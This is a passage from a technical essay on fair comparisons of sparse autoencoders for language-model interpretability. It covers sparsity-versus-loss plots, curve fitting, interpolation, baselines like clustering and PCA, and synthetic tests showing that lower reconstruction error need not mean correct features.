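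A different ablation only changes D, so the choice matters less on this plot than elsewhere. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the Gated SAE paper, wrote in an online discussion that he didn't think zero ablation was a great baseline. The team had used it mostly to stay consistent with Anthropic's earlier work, and because mean ablation requires specifying where the mean comes from. The updated paper therefore listed all the losses so readers could rescale the results.

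Plotting loss recovered on a linear axis puts the best SAEs close together near 100%. The conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) plots results for layer 20 this way, with L0 on a log axis and loss recovered running from 0.7 to 1. Among the Gated SAEs for the residual stream, one with an L0 of 29.3 recovered 98.62% and one with an L0 of 123.4 recovered 99.58%. These two points would be about 3% of the axis apart, although the excess loss was 0.235 for the first SAE and 0.071 for the second. On a log axis for the unrecovered share, they would be as far apart as 30% and 9%.

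### When the excess loss is close to zero

A log axis works badly when SAEs do almost no damage. These are the five Gated SAEs with the lowest L1 coefficients at the attention output of layer 20, where the original loss was again 2.5426:

| λ | Loss with SAE | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5443 | 0.0017 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5442 | 0.0016 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5427 | 0.0001 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5435 | 0.0009 |
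| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5405 | −0.0021 |

On a log axis, the drop from 0.0016 to 0.0001 is as long as a drop from 1.6 to 0.1, and the next SAE looks nine times worse than the one at 0.0001. On a linear axis with room for the residual-stream SAEs, these five would be indistinguishable. The 0.0001 is itself uncertain because the paper gives losses to only four decimal places. Rounding alone allows an excess anywhere from zero, which is infinitely far down a log axis, to 0.0002.

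Sampling error adds to this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on over a million tokens. If the change in loss from inserting an SAE had a standard deviation of 0.3 across tokens, and the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.0003. An excess loss of 1.3851 would be known almost exactly and one of 0.0016 to within about 40%, but one of 0.0001 could not be distinguished from zero.

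The last SAE can't be plotted on a log axis because its excess loss is negative. The SAE with the lowest λ at the MLP output of the same layer also had a negative excess loss, −0.0056. With the standard error assumed above, neither value would be due to sampling error. The authors attributed the much larger negative values at layer 27 to differences between the test text and Gemma's pretraining data, and the same mismatch could be responsible here.

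Plotting software often drops points with zero or negative excess loss from a log scale without warning. This removes the SAEs with the lowest measured loss, so the curve appears to end earlier or level off. If the true excess is so close to zero that measurement error determines its sign, only the SAEs whose errors happened to be positive remain, and their average will be too high.

A log axis can't show excess loss that is zero or negative. A researcher can instead use a symmetric log axis, which is linear in a narrow band around zero and logarithmic outside it. The sampling error can set the width of the band. Another option is to plot KL divergence, which can't be negative. If most SAEs at a site have an excess loss near zero, though, a linear axis with error bars is less misleading than any log plot.

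In many comparisons, the added loss never gets close enough to zero for this to matter. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* fine-tuned the language model around its SAEs, which reduced the added loss to between 0.01 and 0.17, a range that fits on a log axis. However, fine-tuning can also improve the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the SAE, so the loss could more easily fall below the original model's.

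### Plotting the damage against 1/L0

Bostock proposed plotting the "performance hit" against 1/L0, so that sparser SAEs are further to the right. The performance hit, y, is the excess loss divided by the excess loss from mean ablation. It is the unrecovered share of the loss, so it runs from 0 for a harmless SAE to 1 for one that is as bad as ablation.

Bostock wanted a single number for how much better one method is than another, which is hard to read off a plot with five or six curves close together. In the Gated SAE paper's results, Bostock found that each method's residual-stream points lay roughly on a straight line through the origin. The line for ordinary SAEs was about 2.7 times as steep as the line for Gated SAEs, so ordinary SAEs did about 2.7 times as much damage at the same L0.

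A straight line can't be right for very sparse SAEs, because y should level off at 1. Bostock therefore fitted a Hill curve, which biologists use to describe, for example, how the share of occupied binding sites on a protein rises with the concentration of a drug. With x = 1/L0, the formula is

y = x^h / (K^h + x^h)

K is the value of x at which y is one half, so 1/K is the L0 at which the SAE does half as much damage as ablation. A higher K is better, because the SAE can get sparser before it does that much damage. The exponent h, called the Hill coefficient, sets how quickly the damage changes with sparsity. While y is small, doubling L0 divides y by about 2^h.

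For the residual stream, h = 1 worked well, which leaves only K to fit. The MLP and attention outputs needed other values of h. Bostock's fitted values were:

| Site | K, ordinary | K, Gated | h, ordinary | h, Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.04 | 6.28 | 1.01 | 0.816 |
| MLP output | 1.16 | 7.29 | 0.461 | 0.383 |
| Attention output | 0.256 | 1.28 | 0.826 | 0.600 |

Bostock reported that Gated SAEs raise K by a factor of about five to six and lower h by a factor of about 1.3. Because their h is lower, they gain less from each doubling of L0. Doubling L0 halves the damage for ordinary residual-stream SAEs but reduces it by only about 43% for Gated ones, so the Gated SAEs' advantage shrinks as L0 rises.

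The Hill curve is closely related to a log-log plot. Since 1 − y = K^h / (K^h + x^h), dividing y by 1 − y cancels the denominators:

y / (1 − y) = (x/K)^h = (K × L0)^(−h)

This is a power law in L0. Taking logs gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = −h ln L0 − h ln K

The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, so a Hill curve is a straight line with slope −h when log-odds are plotted against log L0. The ratio y / (1 − y) is the increase in loss the SAE causes divided by the increase it avoids relative to ablation.

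When y is small, 1 − y is close to 1, so the log-odds are almost the same as log y, and the commenter's plot agrees with Bostock's. For the four residual-stream SAEs at layer 20, the slopes are −0.96, −0.98 and −0.96 for the log-odds, and −0.89, −0.92 and −0.93 for log excess loss. The log-odds line is slightly straighter, but four training runs are too few to tell whether the difference is more than chance.

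### How far to trust the Hill fit

K is extrapolated beyond the SAEs that were trained. At layer 20, no SAE at any of the three sites increased loss by more than 36% as much as ablation did, and none on the residual stream exceeded 10%. The fitted K for Gated residual-stream SAEs puts the halfway point to ablation's loss increase at an L0 of 0.16, where at least five tokens in six would have no active latents.

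The sixfold improvement in K applies only at that extreme. According to the same fitted curves, an ordinary SAE needs an L0 of about 30 to keep the damage to 3% of ablation, and a Gated SAE needs about 11. That is a factor of 2.7, in a range that includes SAEs of both types.

K and h also depend on the ablation. Bostock defined y using mean ablation, but the Gated SAE paper's figures use zero ablation, and the fitted values match those figures. Changing the ablation multiplies every y by a constant, which moves a plot of log y up or down but changes the shape of a plot of log-odds. Suppose mean ablation raised the loss half as much as zero ablation at layer 20's residual stream. A line through the sparsest and densest of the four ordinary SAEs would then have h = 1.01 instead of 0.96, and K would fall from 1.19 to 0.49.

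Zero ablation also undermines the reason for choosing a Hill curve. An SAE with no active latents still outputs its decoder bias, the constant vector b, which can raise the loss much less than a vector of zeros does. At the MLP output of layer 6, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 0.2 still recovered 42% of the loss, so its y was 0.58. With mean ablation, y should level off near 1 as L0 falls, as long as b is close to the mean activation.

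Bostock compared the Hill curve with two simpler formulas, neither of which levels off. A straight line in 1/L0 with an intercept also predicts damage even from an SAE with unlimited active latents, unless the intercept is zero. A power law, y = ax^h, avoids this because it passes through the origin. Bostock acknowledged that either formula looked as though it would fit some of the MLP and attention results.

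The attention results test the Hill curve harder than the residual stream results do, because y covers a wider range, from 0.31 down to 0.03 for the ten ordinary SAEs at layer 20. When each formula is fitted to these points with a least-squares line, the power law misses y by about 4.5% on average and the Hill curve by about 6.5%. The power law is the simpler formula and fits slightly better, though both have two parameters. Neither result is much evidence about other models or layers, and in some of Bostock's own experiments h seemed to be greater than 1. Those experiments used transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a different activation from the one they receive.

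A 1/L0 axis has the drawback of giving most of its length to the sparsest SAEs. If the axis runs from 0 to 1/10, SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 20 take up half of it, and all those with an L0 above 100 fall in the tenth nearest zero. A curve fitted to y by ordinary least squares has a similar bias, because large values of y dominate the errors. Bostock's curve for ordinary attention SAEs predicts a y of 0.025 at an L0 of 329.7, where the measured value was 0.034. The difference is barely visible on linear axes, but the curve understates the damage by more than a quarter.

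Bostock preferred the Hill curve partly because sweeps over many L1 coefficients often produced extremely sparse SAEs, which would break an automated fit of the other formulas. The Hill curve makes sense for such sweeps, provided that y is measured against mean ablation. When every SAE raises the loss by less than about a tenth as much as ablation does, plotting log excess loss against log L0 gives nearly the same line and doesn't require an ablation.

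## How can two curves be compared fairly?

There are two ways to measure the gap between two curves. The vertical gap is the difference in error between SAEs with the same L0, and the horizontal gap is the difference in L0 between SAEs with the same error. Three of the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B happen to show both:

| Type | L0 | Excess loss |
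|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 0.4855 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.2505 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 0.4867 |

The Gated SAE adds 48% less loss at almost the same L0, and uses 56% fewer latents at almost the same loss. A researcher who has time to examine about 28 latents per token needs the first number, and one who can tolerate an excess loss of about 0.49 needs the second.

The horizontal gap also depends on how steep the curve is, as the log-log plots showed. Suppose an old method has an error of 0.20 at an L0 of 50, and a new one has an error of 0.19 at the same L0. If doubling L0 would halve the old method's error, the old method would reach 0.19 at an L0 of about 53, so the new method needs about 5% fewer active latents for the same error. If doubling L0 would only lower the old method's error to 0.19, the new method needs 50% fewer. The vertical gap is 5% in both cases. In general, if error is proportional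 to L0 to the power −p, multiplying the error by r is equivalent to multiplying L0 by r^(1/p), which is far from 1 when p is small.

The MLP output at the same layer of Gemma-7B has a much shallower curve. At an L0 of about 24, the Gated SAE has 30% less excess loss than the ordinary one, a smaller gain than on the residual stream. But a Gated SAE reaches an excess loss of 0.0141 at an L0 of 46.6, while the ordinary SAEs only reached it at an L0 of 321.1, so the Gated SAE uses 85% fewer active latents for the same loss. Only 57% of the latents in that ordinary SAE were alive, which probably flattened its curve. Both percentages describe the same two curves, so a paper that gives only the horizontal gap can make a modest improvement look very large.

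### Estimating the error between trained SAEs

Methods with a sparsity penalty rarely produce SAEs with matching L0s. When Gao and colleagues compared types of SAE at an L0 of 128, only the TopK SAEs had exactly that value. They estimated the others by piecewise-linear interpolation in log-log space, which means joining neighbouring points with straight lines on log-log axes and reading off the error at the L0 they wanted. Between two SAEs with L0s of k₁ and k₂ and errors of E₁ and E₂, the estimate at k is

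ln E = (1 − t) ln E₁ + t ln E₂, where t = ln(k/k₁) / ln(k₂/k₁)

The ordinary SAEs at layer 20's residual stream allow a test of this method. Two of them have L0s of 16.0 and 46.4 and excess losses of 0.9409 and 0.3496. Two more lie between them, trained with a slightly higher learning rate, so we can compare the estimates with measurements:

| L0 | Measured excess loss | Log-log estimate | Linear estimate |
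|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.838 |
| 27.8 | 0.486 | 0.563 | 0.711 |

Linear interpolation is too high both times because a straight line between two points on a flattening curve lies above the curve. Overestimating the loss exaggerates the advantage of a rival method that has a measured point at the same L0. The Gated SAE with an L0 of 28.0 has 48% less excess loss than the measured ordinary SAE, but it appears to have 55% less when compared with the log-log estimate and 65% less when compared with the linear one. Log-log interpolation is the better default, though it can still be off by 16% over a gap this wide. Training another SAE near the L0 of interest is safer.

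Extrapolation is worse than interpolation because there is no measured point on the far side to limit the error. A log-log line through the ordinary MLP-output SAEs with L0s of 24.5 and 56.8 predicts an excess loss of 0.0100 at an L0 of 321.1, but the measured value was about 40% higher.

Measuring a horizontal gap can require extrapolation that is easy to overlook. At layer 6's residual stream, no ordinary SAE had an excess loss below 0.285, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of only 7.0 had 0.168. Nobody knows how many latents an ordinary SAE would need to match that loss, so the saving there has not been measured. A horizontal comparison should only cover errors that both methods reached.

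### The Gated SAE benchmark

These numbers come from a benchmark of 28 sites. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, along with the MLP output, attention output and residual stream at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. At each site they trained several SAEs of each type with different values of λ and compared L0 against loss recovered.

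"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated and ordinary SAEs at equal training compute. The Gated training loss runs the decoder twice, so each step takes about 50% more compute than for an ordinary SAE of the same width. The ordinary SAEs were therefore given 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B). This favored the ordinary SAEs, since much of the training time goes into running the language model or reading stored activations, which the Gated loss doesn't slow down. The gap between the two types was larger when SAEs of equal width were compared on the one-layer model.

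The learning rates don't seem to have been chosen to favour Gated SAEs either. All the Gated SAEs used 0.0003, a value tuned for ordinary SAEs on the one-layer model. On the larger models, the ordinary SAEs used a higher learning rate to suit a rescaled loss, but this change made no noticeable difference to the frontier.

At many sites, the Gated SAEs needed roughly half the L0 to recover the same loss. The savings varied with the site and the loss chosen, as the 56% and 85% at layer 20 show. According to the paper's main text, the Gated SAEs were better at every site, but an appendix mentions one exception among the MLP-output and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B.

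Rajamanoharan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the gap might be easy to close. Ordinary SAEs have no threshold to remove very weakly active latents, which inflate their L0, but researchers could prune these latents after training. If an ordinary SAE has an L0 of 60 and a third of its active latents are negligible, zeroing them at test time would lower its L0 to 40 with almost no change in error.

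An experiment in the Gated SAE paper makes this more plausible. When gradient pursuit, the greedy search described earlier, replaced the encoders, the best ordinary decoder was only marginally worse than the best Gated one. The decoders' directions were therefore closer in quality than the original curves suggest, and much of the gap came from how the ordinary encoders chose which latents to activate and how strongly. A comparison with pruned ordinary SAEs would show how much of the benefit requires a new training method.

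### What to hold fixed

Some things have to be identical for a comparison to mean anything: the language model, the site, the test text and the definition of the error metric. The other choices involve trade-offs, because no single setup treats every method equally:

| Held equal | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Width | Methods with expensive training steps, since their extra compute costs them nothing |
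| Training compute | Methods with cheap steps, which can use the savings on more latents or more data |
| Training tokens | Methods that learn quickly, and narrow SAEs if the budget is small |
| Closeness to convergence | Methods that learn slowly, and wide SAEs |
| Learning rate | Whichever method or width the researcher tuned it for |

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for SAEBench, all for the same number of steps. Compute per step grows in proportion to width, so the widest SAEs used about 16 times as much compute as the narrowest. The wide SAEs' lower error shows what extra width can achieve with extra compute, but not whether a narrower SAE trained for longer with the same compute would have done better.

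Using the same learning rate for every SAE can also make a comparison unfair. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the SAE's width, so the maximum is four times lower for an SAE 16 times as wide. The best learning rate for training to convergence was also about four times lower than the best one for a fixed compute budget. A rate tuned in short runs on narrow SAEs could therefore be too high for wide SAEs in long runs.

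Equal width doesn't guarantee an equal number of usable latents. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested a method that forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. At a width of 4,096, about 20% of the latents were dead in the standard ReLU SAEs, compared with almost none with the new method. Some of the method's advantage in reconstruction may come from having more live latents. Keeping latents alive is a real benefit, but a researcher who already has another way to do so would probably gain less from the method.

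### Charging for width

A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, so it can usually match an activation more closely with the same number active. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, an SAE with 131,072 latents has 17% less error at an L0 of 32 than one with 16,384. But they call comparing MSE across widths "not a fair comparison", because choosing from a longer list of latents lets more information through. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct any activation with a single latent.

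Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed charging for this information. They imagine sending a language model's activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how active it is. With M latents, naming one takes log₂ M bits. If its activation takes another B bits, the description length per token is at most roughly

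L0 × (B + log₂ M)

The decoder must also be sent, but only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token on a large dataset. The minimum description length principle is then to choose the SAE that needs the fewest bits among those with an acceptable error.

For a GPT-2 small SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. An extremely wide SAE, with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its total as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to name the latent by 7 instead of adding 7. Adding gives 2,006 bits, so the GPT-2 SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a far smaller margin. The comparison also favors that SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance,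 while the other two methods lose nothing.

Comparing the GPT-4 SAEs at equal description length instead of equal L0 makes little difference. With 7 bits per activation, each active latent takes 24 bits to describe in the wider SAE and 21 in the narrower one. At an L0 of 32, the wider SAE therefore uses 768 bits, which is enough for about 37 active latents in the narrower one. According to the fitted formula, the wider SAE would still have 16% less error, compared with 17% at equal L0. Making an SAE eight times as wide adds only three bits per active latent, so moderate increases in width add very little to description length.

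It can make more difference to which latents an SAE should learn. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can split them into three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting never hurts the reconstruction and always lowers L0, because tokens with both concepts need one latent instead of two. To count the bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on:

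| Tokens with both concepts | L0 without split | L0 with split | Bits without split | Bits with split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

If A and B are independent, and therefore rarely appear together, the split makes the description slightly longer. It shortens the description once more than about a quarter of the tokens with A also have B. The split SAE would look better on a plot against L0 in both cases.

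They tested the idea by training SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and comparing those with the same test error. The shortest description came from an SAE with intermediate width and L0, whose latents looked like pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 learned small fragments, and wider, sparser ones learned something close to whole digits. Strokes do seem the most sensible parts for a digit, but that is a judgement by eye on one small dataset. The information measure that Bricken and colleagues tried on a language model was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues also explored a description-length evaluation while building SAEBench, but it isn't among the eight metrics they published.

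### Crossing curves, repeat runs and selected points

A ranking at one L0 may not hold at another. In SAEBench, the seven types of SAE differed clearly in loss recovered at L0s below 100, with BatchTopK first and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most performed about equally well. Someone who tested only at an L0 of 300 might conclude that the choice of SAE hardly matters, even though there is a clear winner at 50.

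Many evaluation scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a new method can appear to improve a score just because its SAEs have a different L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to train several SAEs with L0s spread from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. An advantage that persists across the whole range is also less likely to be noise.

Some curves cross. Brzozowski and Chung combined their method with p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one that behaves more like L0. On Pythia-160M, the combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss at the sparsest end. The fair way to report this is to say which method is better over which range. An average over the sweep would hide the crossing, and it would also depend on the L0s of the SAEs each method happens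 to have. Two methods with identical curves get different averages if most of one method's SAEs have an L0 near 40 and most of the other's have an L0 near 200. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing types of SAE using one of their own plots, which averages over L0s from 40 to 200.

Repeat runs show how large a gap has to be before it means anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list three Gated SAEs at layer 20's residual stream with identical settings. Their L0s ranged from 28.0 to 29.3 and their excess losses from 0.235 to 0.251, so a difference of a few percent between two methods there could easily be chance. At layer 13, two Gated SAEs with identical settings differed far more:

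| Run | L0 | Excess loss | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 146.1 | 0.036 | 67% |
| Second | 96.8 | 0.100 | 64% |

With one run per setting, a reader can't tell whether a point is typical. Several random seeds per setting would be ideal. If that takes too much compute, repeating one or two settings for each method at least gives an idea of how much results vary between seeds.

Many plots show only the SAEs on each method's frontier. This makes them easier to read, but it favors methods with more runs. Suppose the errors of repeat runs have a standard deviation of 5% of their average. The best of ten runs will typically have an error about 8% below the average. On a curve with a slope of −0.16, like the one fitted to GPT-4, an 8% lower error makes one method appear to need about 40% fewer latents than another, even if the two are identical.

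The Gemma-7B plots in the Gated SAE paper show only frontier points, and the effect of leaving out the others varies by site. At layer 20's residual stream, the plot omits five of the eleven ordinary SAEs and none of the ten Gated ones, which makes the ordinary method look more reliable than it was. At layer 13's attention output, it omits a Gated SAE with an L0 of 28.1 and an excess loss of 0.0051. The ordinary SAEs on either side of it, with L0s of 22.6 and 36.5, had excess losses of 0.0055 and 0.0048, so this Gated SAE was no better than an ordinary one. The paper lists the omitted runs in its tables, but plotting them as faint points would make them easier to see.

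Papers from 2026 still vary in how they report these comparisons. Chaudhry and colleagues compared explained variance at a single L0 of about 32, and He and colleagues trained SAEs at target values of 80 and 160. Brzozowski and Chung were more thorough, training ReLU SAEs with four L1 coefficients at each of three widths on two language models. They compared the SAEs at matched L0 and gave the formulas for both reconstruction metrics. They trained on 50 million tokens, then checked that the advantage remained at 500 million. Their p-annealing comparison used three random seeds.

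### Clustering and PCA as baselines

Comparing SAEs only with each other doesn't show how much of their performance a much simpler method could match. Heimersheim tried k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the average of its group. This is like an SAE with an L0 of 1, where the single active latent names the cluster. He used layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with the same numbers of clusters as the SAEs had latents:

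| Layer | Clusters | Variance explained, first figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The correction fixes the missing mean subtraction described earlier. Heimersheim originally reported that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match the clusters, but this result came mostly from the mismatched FVU formulas. With one formula throughout, clustering did about as well as ordinary SAEs and worse than the better types, which often explained more than 90% of the variance. He concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and he thought the SAEs in the comparison might be weak.

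For a baseline with a higher L0, he first ran principal component analysis (PCA), then clustered what the leading components left over. With a total of 4,096 components and clusters, the variance explained was:

| PCA components | L0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 88.7% | 76.0% |
| 50 | 51 | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 101 | 94.1% | 86.0% |
| 200 | 201 | 96.4% | 91.4% |

This method also did roughly as well as ordinary SAEs. However, it uses the same 100 PCA directions for every activation, so it isn't sparse in the sense SAE researchers want. Its L0 of 101 counts those 100 directions plus one that depends on the input. The plot should include this method because it is competitive, and an SAE that fails to beat it has gained nothing in reconstruction from choosing different latents for different inputs.

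A baseline also gives the vertical axis a reference point. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance has an FVU of 0.10, which is 64% less error than clustering with 4,096 clusters at layer 4, but only 30% less at layer 3.

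## Does a better curve mean better features?

An SAE can reach the best corner of the plot without explaining anything. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct any activation with a single latent, but it wouldn't break the activation into parts. A researcher would learn no more from knowing which latent was active than from the activation itself. Karvonen et al. and Gao et al. both use this limiting case to argue that a better curve isn't a goal in itself.

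No real SAE comes near this limit. If activations were spread evenly over all directions of a 768-dimensional space, reaching an FVU of 0.1 at an L0 of 1 would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. The practical question is whether SAEs of ordinary width and sparsity can also get better curves from worse latents. Researchers can test this on artificial activations, whose true features they know.

### A correct SAE with a higher error

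In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built activations from 50 features whose directions are at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature is present in about a third of inputs and the rarest in 5%. Randomly generated correlations make some features more likely to appear together and others less likely. Inputs contain 11 features on average, so the true L0 is 11.

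They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 18, it still had many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of several features.

Next, they built a correct SAE by hand, copying the true directions into its encoder and decoder, and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. On 100,000 test inputs, its MSE was 4.88 and the trained SAE's was 2.73, so the SAE with the wrong features had 44% less error at the same L0. It also had less error at the other L0s they tested below 11. A plot covering only those L0s would make a training method that always found the correct features look worse than existing methods.

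With five active latents, the correct SAE leaves out about six of the eleven features in an average input. Each feature has a size of about 1, and the omitted ones are the smaller ones, so the squared error is roughly 5. An SAE with five active latents can do better only if each latent also reconstructs some of what is missing.

### Why mixing features lowers the error

A two-feature example from the paper's appendix shows how this works. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and the remaining inputs contain neither. Both features have size 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. The table compares a latent that points exactly along feature 1 with one that mixes the two features in a ratio of six to four:

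| Direction of the latent | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Six parts feature 1, four parts feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent makes a small error on every input that has a feature, but its error is never as large as the correct latent's error when both features are present. If there are two latents, one pointing along feature 1 and the other halfway between the features, the error is zero with an L0 of 1, even though no latent represents feature 2 by itself.

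The paper also proves a general theorem. Take an SAE without biases whose latents point exactly along the true features, and which keeps the K largest on each input. Suppose that latent i is sometimes active when feature j is present but latent j has missed the cut. Now tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. If mᵢ and mⱼ are the sizes of the two features, the error from feature j on those inputs changes from mⱼ² to approximately

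mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ

On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller. For example, with sizes of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the tilt reduces the error by 0.20 when feature j is present but left out, and increases it by 0.01 when feature j is absent. For a small enough ε, the reduction always outweighs the increase. The correct dictionary (the full set of directions) is therefore not a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it.

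Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this happen in a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents mixed in features they were correlated with, and the sign of each added component matched the sign of the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

The theorem doesn't quite predict that pattern. The product mᵢmⱼ is positive for every pair of features, so the formula implies positive mixing even when two features are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The results probably differ because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can supply the average contribution of the missing features. A latent then gains only by including features that are present more or less often than usual when it is active, so the sign of the mixing follows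 the correlation.

The theorem also applies to TopK SAEs whenever some inputs have more than k features. In the 50-feature model, inputs have 11 features on average but many have more, so a TopK SAE with k = 11 would still benefit from mixing. BatchTopK avoids this problem because it can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

An SAE that is too sparse early in training may not recover when its L0 is raised later. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training the 50-feature SAE with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, but many latents were still wrong at the end. When they started at 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

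### Looking for the right L0 in a real model

If there is a right L0, researchers need a way to find it without knowing the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes averaging the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions over all pairs of latents. When many latents contain a share of the same feature, their directions are more similar and the average rises. For instance, if two otherwise orthogonal latents each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine is 0.09 instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

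The results on Gemma 2 2B were less clear. At layer 5, the similarity rose sharply up to an L0 of around 200, then stayed nearly flat over a wide range. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents, peaked at about the same L0 across more than 100 tasks. The same analysis of layer 12 suggested an L0 of 200 to 250. Most public SAEs the paper surveyed had an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

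Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their test is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. Locating a bend by eye is unreliable here, as it is with error curves. Sparse probing is also only one measure of quality. Karvonen and colleagues studied the same layer, layer 12, with a wider set of metrics, found that no L0 was best on all of them, and suggested 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

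The toy model also makes strong assumptions. Every activation is exactly a sum of features from a fixed list, each feature has a single direction, and the SAE has one latent for each feature. In the paper, squeezing the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap, left the minimum in roughly the same place. With only 25 latents, the cleanest SAEs still contained some mixing and had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features in an input. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations come from a fixed list of features, so its "true L0" may not be a definite number.

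### When the better curve does have better features

A toy study with the opposite result helps show when to trust the plot. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to store 32 features in eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

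| Type | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

At an L0 of about 4, the TopK SAE is better than the L1 SAE on both reconstruction and sparsity, and it also recovers more features. At an L0 of 9, the TopK SAE has less than a fifth of the error of the L1 SAE with an L0 below 11, but it doesn't recover more features. Within each type, the SAEs with the lowest error are the worst at recovering features.

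These results don't contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because the SAEs here have an L0 above the true L0, not below it. Each feature in Bal's data is present in 5% of inputs, so an average input contains 1.1 of the 22 stored features. Even the sparsest SAE uses almost four times as many latents per input as it needs, so a lower L0 brings it closer to the true value without forcing it to mix features.

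*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the same problem. In 200 training runs on synthetic data, the SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered the whole set of features. They used about ten times as many latents per input as there were features present. A typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent.

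Even a perfect recovery score can be misleading. In the TopK SAE with an L0 of 4, two of the 22 "recovered" features had a latent with a cosine above 0.999 that never activated when the feature was present. Each of the two points almost exactly opposite to another feature and shares a latent with it. The latent's activation can't be negative, so it responds to only one feature in the pair. A score of 20 out of 22 is therefore fairer than 100%, though it doesn't change which SAE did better.

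### Larger synthetic tests

These toy models are tiny, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger one in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, some appear only when a more general feature is present, and an average input has 34 features. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, at L0s from 15 to 45, and matched the learned directions one-to-one with the true ones. Matryoshka SAEs matched best overall, despite poor explained variance.

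Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, choose their latents one at a time, much like gradient pursuit. This gave them very good reconstructions, but they didn't learn the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the extra steps fitted noise from the overlap between features, which supports Bricken and colleagues' doubts about iterative searches.

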